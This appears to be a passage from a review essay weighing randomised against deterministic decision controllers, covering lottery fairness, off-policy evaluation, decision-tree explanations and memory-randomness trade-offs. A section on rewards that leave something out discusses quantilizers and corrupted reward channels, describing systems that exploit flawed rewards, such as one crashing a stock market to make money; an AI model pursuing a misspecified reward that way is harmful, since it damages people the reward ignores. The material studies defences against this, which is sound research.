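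Their second argument is that predicted scores are uncertain, but a ranking treats small differences between them as real. They tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people, aiming to direct help to those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. With one type of model, 64.3 per cent of the top-ranked quarter stayed out of work that long. The researchers then retrained the model 11 times on random halves of the training data. People whom every version placed in the top quarter got help outright, and those on whom the versions disagreed entered a lottery. The lottery allocated about a third of the places, yet the share of those selected who stayed out of work for at least a year fell only to 64.1 per cent, because the ranking had been nearly arbitrary for the people in the lottery. This is the best evidence in the paper, and it does not depend on accepting Broome's theory.

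#### Being rejected everywhere

A third argument is that randomising can leave fewer people rejected by every decision-maker they face. If several employers use the same ranking, they all reject the same applicants. Suppose five employers each interview a quarter of the same pool. With one shared deterministic ranking, 75 per cent of applicants get no interview anywhere. With five independent lotteries that give everyone an equal chance, the figure is $0.75^5$, or about 24 per cent, and weighted lotteries fall between the two. In one of the simulations by Jain and colleagues, with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20 per cent and lowered expected utility by 2 per cent.

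Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that what matters is who gets a job, and that the number of jobs is fixed. An employer whose first choice has gone elsewhere hires the next person on the list. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, 10 people go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. This reply is right about jobs, and it greatly weakens the argument wherever each person can take only one of the goods. It has less force for goods that the same person can receive several times, such as interviews or medical consultations. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that an interview is worth much to someone who never gets the job, but they concede that it can bring practice and confidence.

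They also question Broome's theory, saying that he gives no argument for his intuition that people whose claims are only slightly weaker should have some chance. Perhaps fairness requires giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. And even if the ideal is a weighted lottery, a badly weighted one can be further from it than no lottery. If two people ought to have chances of 0.9 and 0.1, giving the good to the first outright is closer to the ideal than tossing a fair coin.

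That makes the weights important, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can work them out. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014) object to weighted lotteries on roughly these grounds in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths of Claims*, and Sharadin argues in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* that the objection fails. Jain and colleagues answer that every method of allocation, including a deterministic ranking, has to measure something uncertain. This is a fair point against anyone who wants to rank people by the strength of their claims, because a ranking also depends on measuring those claims. But a ranking requires only their order, whereas a weighted lottery also requires an estimate of how much stronger one claim is than another.

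Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, rejects the more modest view that lotteries are only for breaking ties. Vredenburgh argues that decision thresholds, such as a minimum income for a loan, are sometimes unfair, particularly where the criteria are arbitrary and highly standardised, and that a lottery would be fairer.

The people affected by a decision may not want it randomised. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public what should happen when two equally good models disagree about a person. Of six approaches, including a human expert, a more complex model and a random choice, respondents liked the human expert best and the random choice least. They also strongly opposed ignoring the disagreement and using one of the models, which is what a deterministic system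 normally does. The survey did not ask specifically about scarce goods, for which Meyer and colleagues note that people usually do regard lotteries as fair. Still, a public body that introduced a lottery should expect to have to explain it and convince the losers that the draw was honest.

Even supporters of this argument limit it to comparative claims. Jain and colleagues say that randomising verdicts in criminal trials would be unfair, because each defendant has a right to a judgement on the facts of their own case. A self-driving car's choice of lane doesn't divide scarce goods either, so the argument doesn't apply to most of the controllers that worry supporters of determinism.

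### Learning from past decisions

A record of past decisions shows only the results of actions the controller took. An employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. If a deterministic controller always does the same thing in a given situation, its records contain nothing about the alternatives in that situation, however long it runs. A randomised controller sometimes tries the alternatives, so an evaluator can use its records to estimate how a different controller would have performed. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation.

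The simplest method is inverse-propensity weighting. For each of $n$ past decisions, the record must contain the situation $x_i$, the action $a_i$, the result $r_i$ and the probability $\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)$ with which the old controller chose that action. The estimated average result of a new controller $\pi$ is

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)} \, r_i.$$

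The fraction gives extra weight to actions the old controller took less often than the new one would. The old controller takes action $a$ in situation $x$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, which cancels the denominator, so the estimate is correct on average. This works only if the old controller had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

Suppose a delivery firm has records of 200 trips, 100 in light traffic and 100 in heavy. The old controller chose the motorway with probability 0.8 in light traffic and 0.2 in heavy. It therefore made 80 motorway trips in light traffic, of which 72 arrived on time, and 20 in heavy traffic, of which 6 did. The firm wants to know what would happen if its vans always took the motorway. The raw records suggest that 78 of 100 motorway trips, or 78 per cent, would be on time, but most of those trips were in light traffic. The weighted estimate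 is

$$\frac{1}{200}\left(\frac{72}{0.8} + \frac{6}{0.2}\right) = \frac{90 + 30}{200} = 60 \text{ per cent}.$$

This is correct for a firm that makes half its trips in light traffic, where 90 per cent of motorway trips are on time, and half in heavy traffic, where 30 per cent are. If the old controller had never used the motorway in heavy traffic, the records would have been consistent with any figure from 45 to 95 per cent.

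Here randomness helps the evaluator, contrary to the claim that it always hampers testing. But the method has limits, and its experiments can lead to bad outcomes. The old controller sent 20 vans down a congested motorway, and only 6 arrived on time. When the decisions concern loans or medical treatment, someone has to bear the harm from such experiments.

The method's main limitation is noise in its estimates. Each successful motorway trip in heavy traffic counts five times, and would count a hundred times if the old controller had taken the motorway in such traffic only once in a hundred times. In long runs, the weights multiply from step to step. If the old controller tossed a fair coin at each of 20 steps, only about one record in a million would match any particular deterministic sequence of actions. The method therefore suits single decisions, such as choosing a route, much better than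 long sequences of decisions, such as driving along that route.

A firm could also get varied data without chance, by using the motorway every fifth working day. But a fixed rota may coincide with some other pattern. Every fifth working day is the same day of the week, and if that day has unusual traffic, the records will be misleading. Random draws protect against such coincidences without anyone having to anticipate them.

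No such records of the machine itself exist before deployment, so until then an auditor has to rely on records from elsewhere. Records of a randomised predecessor or a supervised trial can help to evaluate the controller that follows, even if it is deterministic. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a related problem in hiring, where a single shared algorithm tends to favour familiar types of candidate and so yields little information about the rest. They accept that this is a disadvantage, but point out that a single algorithm need not be deterministic and that firms regularly experiment with the ones they use.

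### Rewards that leave something out

The arguments so far assume that the designer has written down the right reward. Often the reward leaves something out, and a controller that maximises it will find actions that score well but do harm. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the safety of advanced AI, proposed limiting the damage by choosing actions at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the idea with a system whose task is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

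Taylor's design, the quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution $\gamma$ over actions, for instance the actions a person might take, each with its usual probability. It sorts the actions by expected reward, keeps the best fraction $q$ and draws one of those at random. With $q = 1$ it imitates the trusted distribution, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches a pure maximiser.

The guarantee follows in two lines. Let $c(a) \geq 0$ be the hidden harm of action $a$, which the reward doesn't measure. Keeping only a fraction $q$ of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most $1/q$, so the quantilizer's probabilities $Q(a)$ satisfy $Q(a) \leq \gamma(a)/q$, and therefore

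$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \leq \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantilizer that draws from the top 10 per cent causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and one that draws from the top 1 per cent causes at most 100 times as much. According to MIRI, Taylor also shows that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions. One scores highest on the reward but does 1,000 units of harm, and the rest do none. Sampling from the trusted distribution does 1 unit of harm on average. A maximiser picks the bad action every time and does 1,000 units. The 10 per cent quantilizer picks it once in a hundred times, so it does 10 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely to be safe even for someone who can't tell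 which apple is rotten.

Randomness is essential here unless the controller chooses an action that people often take. A deterministic controller puts probability 1 on a single action. If that action has probability 0.001 under the trusted distribution $\gamma$, the bound on harm is 1,000 times the trusted amount instead of 10 times. If it has probability 0.5, the controller does at most twice the trusted amount of harm and doesn't need to randomise.

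The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The trusted distribution must do little harm on average, because a limit of 10 times that average gives little reassurance if the average is large. The harm must also be of a kind that the trusted distribution already has some small chance of causing. A person's past behaviour doesn't show how likely they would be to do something catastrophic if they have never had the chance. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions should come from and how to estimate the error in them. MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly when the ordinary actions in the distribution tend to have very high or very low expected reward.

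Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. If harm requires a particular sequence of five actions and the controller draws each one from the top 10 per cent, the sequence can become $10^5$ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Most controllers act at every step, so to avoid this they would have to quantilize over whole plans, and few designers have a trusted distribution over plans. The reference entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

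*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) adapts the idea to controllers that learn. In its setting, the reported reward is false in some states, and the learner can't tell which. The proposed agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from all those whose reported reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. If only a small fraction of states are corrupt, it loses little compared with the best possible agent. The protection comes from spreading the choice evenly over many good options. Two common ways of adding randomness have no comparable guarantee, because they mostly favour the highest reported reward and only sometimes try something else.

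A defence against a faulty reward need not rely on chance. Some language models generate several answers and return the one that a second model scores highest. The score is only reliable for typical answers, so the more answers the system compares, the more likely it is to pick one whose score is too high. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer about which the second model is uncertain, then picking the highest as before. Given the same set of answers, that selection is deterministic. This method needs a good measure of uncertainty, whereas a quantilizer needs a good trusted distribution. An auditor would have to examine whichever of the two the designer relied on.

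## The case that size and structure matter more than determinism

Some researchers would judge how easy a controller is to understand by the length of its description and whether a person can find a pattern in it, not by whether it uses chance. People who favour deterministic controllers see chance as the main obstacle to understanding, but these researchers argue that a deterministic controller can have as long a description as a randomised one and be as hard to find a pattern in.

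### What "simple" measures

Randour argues that "simple" has come to mean "small memory and no randomness" because researchers write controllers as state tables and count only the memory states, ignoring the contents of the tables. In one of Randour's examples, two controllers for the same model count as equally simple because each has a single memory state, although one seems easier to explain, verify and build.

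Deterministic controllers for the same task can differ greatly in size. Suppose a robot must reach the centre of a grid whose coordinates $x$ and $y$ run from −100 to 100. A table listing the robot's move in each cell needs $201^2 = 40{,}401$ rows. Randour points out that a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, can do the same job on a grid of any size. One such tree sends the robot left if $x > 0$ and right if $x < 0$, then down if $y > 0$ and up if $y < 0$. In each of the 40,000 cells where neither coordinate is zero, a horizontal step and a vertical step towards the centre are equally good, so there are $2^{40{,}000}$ deterministic memoryless controllers that always take a shortest path. Almost none of them has a description much shorter than its table.

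Randour's other example is a machine that has to repeat one step $N$ times, to store up energy, before it takes another step and starts again. Written as a state table, its controller needs $N + 1$ memory states. An engineer would write a loop with one counter. If $N$ is 1,000, the table has 1,001 memory states and looks complicated, but the loop is easy to understand.

These examples show that a controller with no memory or randomness can be hard to explain, and that one with a lot of memory can be easy to explain. Every controller in them is deterministic, so they don't show that randomness is harmless. A shorter description helps a reader more than it helps a tester, because the counter still takes 1,001 values and a program that checks every reachable state has to visit them all. Randour also has no replacement for counting memory states. There is still no theory of complexity that is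 independent of how one writes the controller.

Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, who praised deterministic controllers for their reproducible behaviour, also see value in small ones. In *An Oracle-Guided Approach to Constrained Policy Synthesis Under Uncertainty* (2025), they write that limiting a controller's complexity, for instance its memory, helps if a human must explain it or even carry it out. One of their case studies, Herman's protocol, is a randomised controller that can be described in a sentence or two. Identical machines in a ring have to settle which of them holds a token. Each stores one bit and can read one neighbour's bit. At every step, a machine whose bit equals its neighbour's tosses a coin for its new bit, and any other machine copies its neighbour. The need for a coin is also easy to explain. If all the bits started out equal, identical machines with a deterministic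 rule would all make the same change at every step, so no machine could ever be singled out to hold the token.

### Why this action and not that one?

Knowing the rule is only part of an explanation, because people also ask about particular actions. In one of Randour's examples, a machine must visit place A and place B with probability at least ½ each, but can visit only one of them in each run. If the controller picks A with probability $p$, it needs $p \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $1 - p \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$, so $p$ must be exactly ½.

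That completely justifies tossing the coin but, as with the robot in the corridor, only the toss explains why the machine went to A this morning and not to B. If software simulates the toss, the starting number of its random-number generator causes the result, but that number is no more a reason for going to A than the spin of a real coin would be. This lack of a reason matters most for rare actions. If a controller brakes with probability 0.95 and swerves with probability 0.05, people will want to know why it swerved, and the 0.05 probability is a poor explanation.

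In a deterministic controller with thousands of rows, an action can be traced to an entry in the table, but this does not explain why the entry is there. The action may have had the highest expected reward, which a computer can confirm but a person may have to take on trust. The choice may also have been arbitrary. For example, the alternating robot in the corridor goes right first only because its designer had to pick a direction, and going left first would work equally well. Each of the $2^{40{,}000}$ grid controllers contains 40,000 choices of this kind, which are still arbitrary even though determinism makes them permanent.

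Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a problem that affects deterministic and randomised controllers alike. Existing methods can show which features of the input influenced an action, but not how the action contributes to the machine's long-term objective. They list communicating a complex policy to its users as an open question, and note that partial observability can make this harder.

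### Turning tables into trees

Researchers can shorten a controller's tables without changing what it does. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, point out that a drawing of a finite-state controller looks clearer than it is. Each circle hides a table of actions, and each arrow may stand for a huge number of observations. They replace the tables behind the circles and arrows with decision trees.

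The method needs observations that consist of separate features, such as "can go left" or "fuel tank full". For each memory state, a program makes two lists. The first pairs every observation with the controller's action. The second pairs every combination of current and next observation with the next memory state, because in this version the memory update can depend on the observation that follows the action.

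The program then turns each list into a tree. If every entry in the list has the same answer, the tree is just that answer. Otherwise the program picks the yes-or-no question that best separates the answers, uses it to split the list in two and repeats the process on each part. The best question is the one that gives the two parts the lowest total entropy, which measures how mixed the answers are, just as it measured the unpredictability of the patrols.

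Suppose a table has eight rows, one for each combination of "wall ahead", "battery low" and "door open", and the action is "turn" if there is a wall ahead and "go" otherwise. Splitting the rows by battery leaves both halves evenly mixed between the two actions, with a total entropy of 2 bits. Splitting them by wall leaves only one action in each half, with a total entropy of 0. The program therefore splits by wall and stops, which replaces the eight rows with one question and two answers. It never stops while a part is still mixed, so the finished trees agree with the tables in every case.

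Trees can also show which features don't matter. In one example, a mouse in a maze observes seven yes-or-no features, and none of the trees tests whether the mouse can go up. To discover that from the tables, a reader would have to compare many rows.

The method doesn't require a deterministic controller. An answer at the end of a branch can be "left with probability ½, right with probability ½", so a tree can show exactly where a controller randomises. The results for six of the 40 controllers that Azeem and colleagues converted show how much the savings vary:

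| Test problem | Memory states | Action table, rows | Action trees, nodes | Memory-update table, rows | Memory-update trees, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (N=6) | 7 | 22 | 9 | 24 | 9 |
| Refuel (N=6) | 5 | 50 | 39 | 555 | 45 |
| Avoid (N=6) | 9 | 447 | 209 | 121,837 | 1,381 |
| Intercept (R=1) | 5 | 575 | 289 | 176,714 | 19,551 |
| Rocks (N=4) | 52 | 627 | 740 | 22,634 | 3,578 |
| Network-prio | 1 | 4,896 | 429 | 4,912 | 1 |

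For the 11 controllers in the first set, the action tables had on average 1.7 times as many rows as the trees had nodes, and the memory-update tables had 13.5 times as many. A further trick, which replaces long jumps between memory states with chains of single steps, raised these averages to 1.87 and 16.37. For the 29 controllers in the second set, the averages without the trick were 1.66 and 5.54. Three of those controllers inflate the 5.54 average because they have only one memory state, so there is nothing to update and the tree shrinks to a single node whatever the size of the table. Without them, the average is about 3.8.

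The savings on actions are modest, and in five of the 40 cases the action trees had more nodes than the table had rows. Some of the memory-update trees are much smaller than their tables but still far too big to read. One controller has only five memory states, which makes it simple by the usual count, but nobody is going to understand it by reading 19,551 nodes.

#### From rules to an explanation

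Small trees didn't always make a controller's overall behaviour obvious either. In the Refuel problem, a rover must cross a 6-by-6 grid on limited fuel, and a move sometimes carries it two cells instead of one. The trees for the controller's first memory state give readable rules: go south, then east, then north to the wall, then west to the wall, refuelling whenever possible. Azeem and colleagues still had to work out that the rover was going in circles. They report that they could reach such an insight from the trees but not from the original tables.

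Even "it goes in circles" doesn't explain why circling works. The rover needs to reach a second fuel station, two cells south and two cells east of its starting corner. It gets there if it slips on both the move south and the move east. Otherwise it returns to the corner, refuels and tries again. The explanation of these rules depends on chance, although all the chance is in the environment.

Azeem and colleagues used tree size as a proxy for explainability and relied on their own "aha" moments in the case studies. They did no user study. Their evidence shows that trees can make a controller much shorter without changing its behaviour, and that researchers who know the method can learn something from the result.

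Azeem and colleagues concede that randomness can make parts of one of their controllers hard to interpret. The controller, which has four memory states and is for treating heart disease, starts with clear advice: do an electrocardiogram, then more tests or medication depending on the result, and an invasive procedure only after a positive stress test. Later it chooses between procedures at random. Azeem and colleagues suggest that a doctor could take a higher probability as a hint that a treatment is better.

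That is risky because the controller randomises at "cutoffs", where the program that built it had stopped exploring the problem. No argument supports these probabilities in the way that one supports setting Randour's coin at ½. Even well-founded probabilities don't always rank the actions. At the patrol game's equilibrium, for instance, the guard's two positions are equally good although their probabilities differ. The heart-disease controller is therefore good evidence that unjustified probabilities hamper explanation, but weaker evidence about randomness in general.

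### Whether people can use the rules

User studies support the idea that a controller's form matters. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) compared controllers in the form of a tree, a paragraph of text and a neural network. Participants worked out the controller's output more accurately and faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the neural network. The difference in accuracy was significant at the 5 per cent level, and the differences in time and in interpretability ratings were significant at the 0.1 per cent level.

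The best form of explanation depends on the reader. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 online participants predicted an agent's actions using a tree, a program or one of two versions of a text. Those with the tree scored a little over one point higher than those with either text. But participants rated one of the texts as more useful than the tree, and those with little computing experience scored about two points higher with that text than with the tree. A developer who tested the trees only on colleagues would probably miss this difference.

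Some people don't want to see a whole tree, even a small one. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, includes reactions to a tree with two features and two layers. One participant found it "more like a program in process", and another wanted to see only their own position on the branch. Highlighting one path is a sensible way to explain a single decision, but an auditor needs the rest of the tree to know what the controller does in other cases.

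Recent work still concentrates on readability. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained neural networks to play video games, then fitted simpler models, including decision trees, to the networks' actions. They showed participants a simpler model alongside situations from the games and asked them to work out which action the network would take. The simpler model only approximates the network, so someone could understand the model perfectly and still be wrong about the network. The trees of Azeem and colleagues avoid this problem because they reproduce the original controller exactly.

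These studies compare ways of describing a controller. They don't compare controllers that randomise with controllers that don't.

### Whether randomness makes behaviour harder to predict

People who work beside a machine usually have to predict it without reading its rules. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), some participants said they guessed an agent's next move on a grid by looking for a pattern in its earlier moves, while others said they tried to imagine the most logical move. Neither method would work well on a grid controller that follows no pattern when choosing between equally good directions, even though that controller is deterministic.

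Randomness does put a ceiling on how well anyone can predict the next action. Even someone who knows the whole rule and the whole history $h$ can be right with probability at most

$$\sum_h \Pr(h) \max_a \pi(a \mid h).$$

The best possible score for predicting a controller's actions is 1 for a deterministic controller and 0.6 for the 60–40 guard. For a controller that tosses a fair coin in one situation out of 20 and is otherwise deterministic, it is $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.975$, so a little randomness lowers the score only slightly. A program described in *Learning Sharing Behaviors with Arbitrary Numbers of Agents* (2018) learned to predict a deterministic agent perfectly and partly or fully random ones with more than 78 per cent accuracy. But people may score far below the maximum, and a long table gives them more chances to make mistakes.

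Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, come closer to testing how both randomness and complexity affect people. They hired 25 online workers for each condition of a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing if they used a "compute" button instead of taking Marvin's advice. They couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, so to do well they had to learn when Marvin was wrong.

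In the simplest condition, Marvin was wrong about all objects of a certain kind, such as small circles, and right about everything else. When the rule for Marvin's errors had two parts instead of one, workers earned less, although the errors were still not random. Bansal and colleagues then made the errors partly random. When Marvin was wrong about only 85 or 70 per cent of the error-prone kind and always right about the rest, workers still learned, and the share making the best choice rose towards 100 per cent. When Marvin was wrong about 85 per cent of the error-prone kind and 15 per cent of the rest, the share stayed close to 50 per cent.

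That last result is striking, but workers also had less to gain from learning the rule once chance was introduced, because accepting advice about a good object was now worth only $0.85 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 1$ cent on average, compared with 4 cents before. The experiment also concerned when an adviser is wrong, not what a controller will do next.

Bansal and colleagues note that errors can look random because a system uses features that the person can't see, such as a hidden sensor reading behind a car's lane change. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers planted faults in AIs that played a strategy game. One AI stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of soldiers. This fault was deterministic, but it would have looked random to a player who didn't count soldiers.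 Players who understood such a fault could work around it, for instance by luring enemies out of the quadrant. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better teammate, and it treats complexity and unpredictability as separate drawbacks.

In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) varied agents' predictability while holding their accuracy constant. Thirty people defended cities from missiles in a video game with the help of agents that aimed the gun. Some agents always missed in the same direction, while others missed in random directions. The two types did about equally well when working alone. With an accurate agent, people destroyed 82 per cent of the missiles if its errors were predictable and 72 per cent if they weren't. They also spent half as long correcting the predictable agent (5.3 seconds against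 10.6) and rated their trust in it higher (7.8 against 6.3 on an 11-point scale). With inaccurate agents, the advantage nearly vanished. People destroyed 60 per cent of the missiles with the predictable type and 58 per cent with the random type, and trusted both equally little.

This study is the best evidence that unpredictable behaviour makes a machine harder to work with, but it doesn't compare deterministic agents with randomised ones, because its predictable agents also had random scatter in their aim. They were easier to use because they had a constant bias that people could learn and correct. The study also didn't ask anyone to explain what an agent had done.

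Designers can also make a machine more predictable without removing any randomness. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) compared a robot that followed the most efficient plan with one that chose its plan so that people could guess the rest after seeing the first action. Participants had to anticipate the order in which the robot would visit five power sources, and steer a second robot to three of them before the first one arrived. The two conditions differed in which plan the robot followed, and neither way of choosing a plan needs a random draw.

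None of these experiments compares deterministic and randomised controllers of the same size and performance, so the claim that randomness hampers explanation still lacks a direct test. Such a test would need at least four controllers that perform equally well: a short and a long one of each kind. Participants would study each controller, predict its next actions and explain some of its past ones. Experimenters should score the predictions against the ceiling in the formula above, because otherwise participants would lose points for random draws that nobody could have foreseen. If size and structure are what matter, participants should fall further below the ceiling with the two long controllers than with the two short ones, whether or not the controllers randomise.

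## Whether memory can replace randomness, and at what cost

If a small deterministic controller performs as well as the best randomised one, a designer has no reason to use random draws. In the corridor, a controller with one bit of memory did better than one that flipped a coin. On some other tasks, no amount of memory can replace randomness, and on others a deterministic controller would work but is large or hard to find.

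### When determinism costs nothing

Deterministic controllers without memory suffice in fully observed MDPs with a single objective. Randour notes that they also suffice for virtually all the classical objectives in games where two players take turns and see everything, so having an opponent is not in itself a reason to randomise. The guard in the patrol example gains from randomising because the attacker has to choose a site without seeing where the guard is.

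A controller with several objectives may not need randomness if the designer ranks them strictly, so that a lower objective matters only when controllers tie on all the higher ones. Main and Randour (2025) prove in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* that some deterministic controller then does at least as well as any randomised one, provided that every expected payoff is finite. They conclude that in many cases randomising is useful only for balancing one payoff against another.

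If the only objective is safety, meaning that the machine must never enter a forbidden state, memory can replace randomness even when the sensors are poor. Suppose a randomised controller for a POMDP guarantees safety. As with the stricter budgets, every action it might draw must be safe, so a deterministic controller can take the first safe action on a list. It has to remember only the set of states the machine might be in, which it updates after each action and observation. With $n$ states there are at most $2^n - 1$ such sets, so finite memory is enough, although 20 states already allow 1,048,575 sets.

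### Where memory works and where it can't

In one of Randour's examples, a machine must keep visiting two places, A and B, for ever, starting each trip from the same junction. A deterministic controller without memory always goes to the same place, but one bit of memory lets it alternate. Tossing a coin on each trip also works. Even if the coin is biased, the machine visits both places infinitely often with probability 1, as long as each has some chance of being chosen on every trip. Alternation is more regular, because it never misses A twice in a row, whereas a machine using a fair coin can be expected to miss A about 19 times in a row at some point in a million trips.

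Memory doesn't help in the example where the machine must reach A and B with probability at least ½ each and a single choice settles which one it reaches. Nothing happens before that choice for the controller to remember, so any deterministic controller reaches A with probability 0 or 1. A deterministic controller can meet the requirement only if the environment supplies the randomness. For example, if the machine first takes a sensor reading whose last digit is equally likely to be odd or even, the controller can go to A when the digit is odd and to B when it is even. Bystanders who can't see the reading will find this controller no easier to predict than a randomised one.

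Memory can sometimes replace randomness, but a controller may need a lot of it. Suppose a machine repeats the same trip for ever and must use a certain road on exactly 37 per cent of trips in the long run. A controller that tosses a weighted coin before each trip can do this without memory. A deterministic finite-state controller whose observations never change eventually repeats a cycle. The shortest cycle that gives exactly 37 per cent is 100 trips long, so the controller needs at least 100 memory states. If 37 per cent is only an upper limit, 19 states are enough to use the road on 7 trips in every 19, or 36.8 per cent of trips.

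Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, note that the best deterministic controllers for several objectives may need arbitrarily large memory. They also give an example where a little memory helps a lot. A deterministic controller without memory can reach each of two goals with probability 0.7. One that acts differently on its first visit to a particular state reaches one goal with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.8.

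### Drawing once instead of every time

Kuhn's theorem states that choosing an action at random at every step is equivalent to choosing a complete deterministic plan at random at the start and following it. For any controller of either kind, one of the other kind produces every possible run with the same probability. The theorem requires perfect recall, meaning that the controller never forgets what it has observed and done. Kuhn proved it for finite games, and Aumann extended it to infinite ones.

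Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin on each of three mornings to decide whether to go left or right. It could instead make all three tosses beforehand and write down the results as a deterministic plan, such as "left, right, right". Each of the eight possible plans has probability 1/8. If the robot's choices depend on what it observes, it has to toss a coin in advance for every possible history.

To go the other way, let $q(\sigma)$ be the probability of drawing plan $\sigma$ at the start. After history $h$, some plans are ruled out, because they would have taken different actions by now. A controller that draws at every step should take action $a$ with the probability that the remaining plans give it:

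$$\pi(a \mid h) = \frac{\sum_{\sigma \text{ fits } h,\ \sigma(h) = a} q(\sigma)}{\sum_{\sigma \text{ fits } h} q(\sigma)}.$$

The theorem implies that a randomised controller's expected reward is the average of the expected rewards of its deterministic plans. At least one of those plans must do as well as the average. So if the only requirement concerns a single expected reward, then for any randomised controller, some deterministic plan does at least as well, even in a POMDP. The argument fails when there are two requirements, because an average of plans can meet both even if every plan fails one of them.

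The deterministic plan may also need more memory than any machine has. The best controller for a POMDP may require infinite memory (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026, *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

Kuhn's theorem fails when memory is finite. A controller that tosses a fair coin at every step forever needs no memory. Main and Randour observe that imitating it with one random draw at the start would take uncountably many plans, infinitely many of which require infinite memory. If its observations never change, a deterministic machine with finite memory eventually repeats the same cycle of actions, so it can't follow a sequence that never starts repeating. Under the same conditions, a machine with 1,000 memory states that draws only its starting state at random can produce at most 1,000 different sequences of actions, whereas 20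 coin tosses have 1,048,576 possible outcomes.

### Mixing a few deterministic controllers

A designer who cares only about averages doesn't need all those sequences. Main and Randour consider an MDP with $d$ payoffs, such as a reward and a cost, each with a finite expected value under every controller. They prove that if a randomised controller achieves some combination of expected payoffs, the designer can achieve the same combination by picking one of at most $d + 1$ deterministic controllers at random at the start. If some expected values are infinite, this method can still get as close to the combination as the designer likes.

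The reason is geometric. Each deterministic controller's expected payoffs are the $d$ coordinates of a point, and choosing between controllers at random gives weighted averages of their points. Main and Randour show that these averages include all the expected payoffs a randomised controller can achieve. By Carathéodory's theorem, each of them is a weighted average of at most $d + 1$ of the original points. In two dimensions, for instance, every point of a polygon lies in a triangle whose corners are corners of the polygon.

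One example is a commuter who can cycle or take the train during a strike. In Randour's version, the train is delayed three times in four, and after a delay the commuter can try again or fetch the bicycle. The commuter wants to arrive within 40 minutes with probability above 0.9 and to take less than 27 minutes on average. No deterministic plan does both, but the commuter can by choosing at random between two plans at the start: always wait for the train, or try the train twice and then cycle. The second plan also needs memory, because the commuter has to count the attempts.

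This result greatly reduces how much randomness an auditor might have to accept. With two payoffs, the auditor could examine three deterministic controllers and the single random draw that chooses among them. But each run follows only one controller, and neither of the commuter's plans meets both requirements by itself. Delgrange and colleagues remark that all products should have the same design, not a random one. A manufacturer that made the draw once for each machine would sell some customers a machine that always fails one of the requirements.

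### Computing costs point both ways

Requiring a controller to be deterministic makes it harder to compute in constrained MDPs but, in theory, easier to compute in POMDPs when the controller has a fixed amount of memory.

#### One budget and full sight

Take a constrained MDP in which every run ends, and let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ during a run. Let $c(s,a)$ be the cost of that action, $B$ the budget and $\mu(s)$ the probability of starting in state $s$. The best randomised controller comes from maximising $\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,x(s,a)$ over non-negative values of $x$ that satisfy

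$$\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \leq B, \qquad \sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \sum_{s,a} T(s,a,s')\,x(s,a) \ \text{ for every } s'.$$

The equation sets the number of actions taken in each state equal to the number of arrivals there. These formulas never multiply one unknown by another, so this is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently. In state $s$, the controller then takes action $a$ with probability equal to $x(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $x$ over all actions in that state.

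With a single budget, the best controller has to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. A linear programme of this form always has a best solution in which the number of positive $x(s,a)$ is at most one more than the number of visited states. Each visited state has at least one positive $x(s,a)$, so at most one state can have two.

Determinism would require exactly one positive $x(s,a)$ in every visited state. That condition isn't linear, and it makes the problem NP-hard. Delgrange and colleagues prove a similar result for two goals by encoding the subset-sum problem as an MDP. This is the problem of deciding whether any of a given set of whole numbers add up to a given total.

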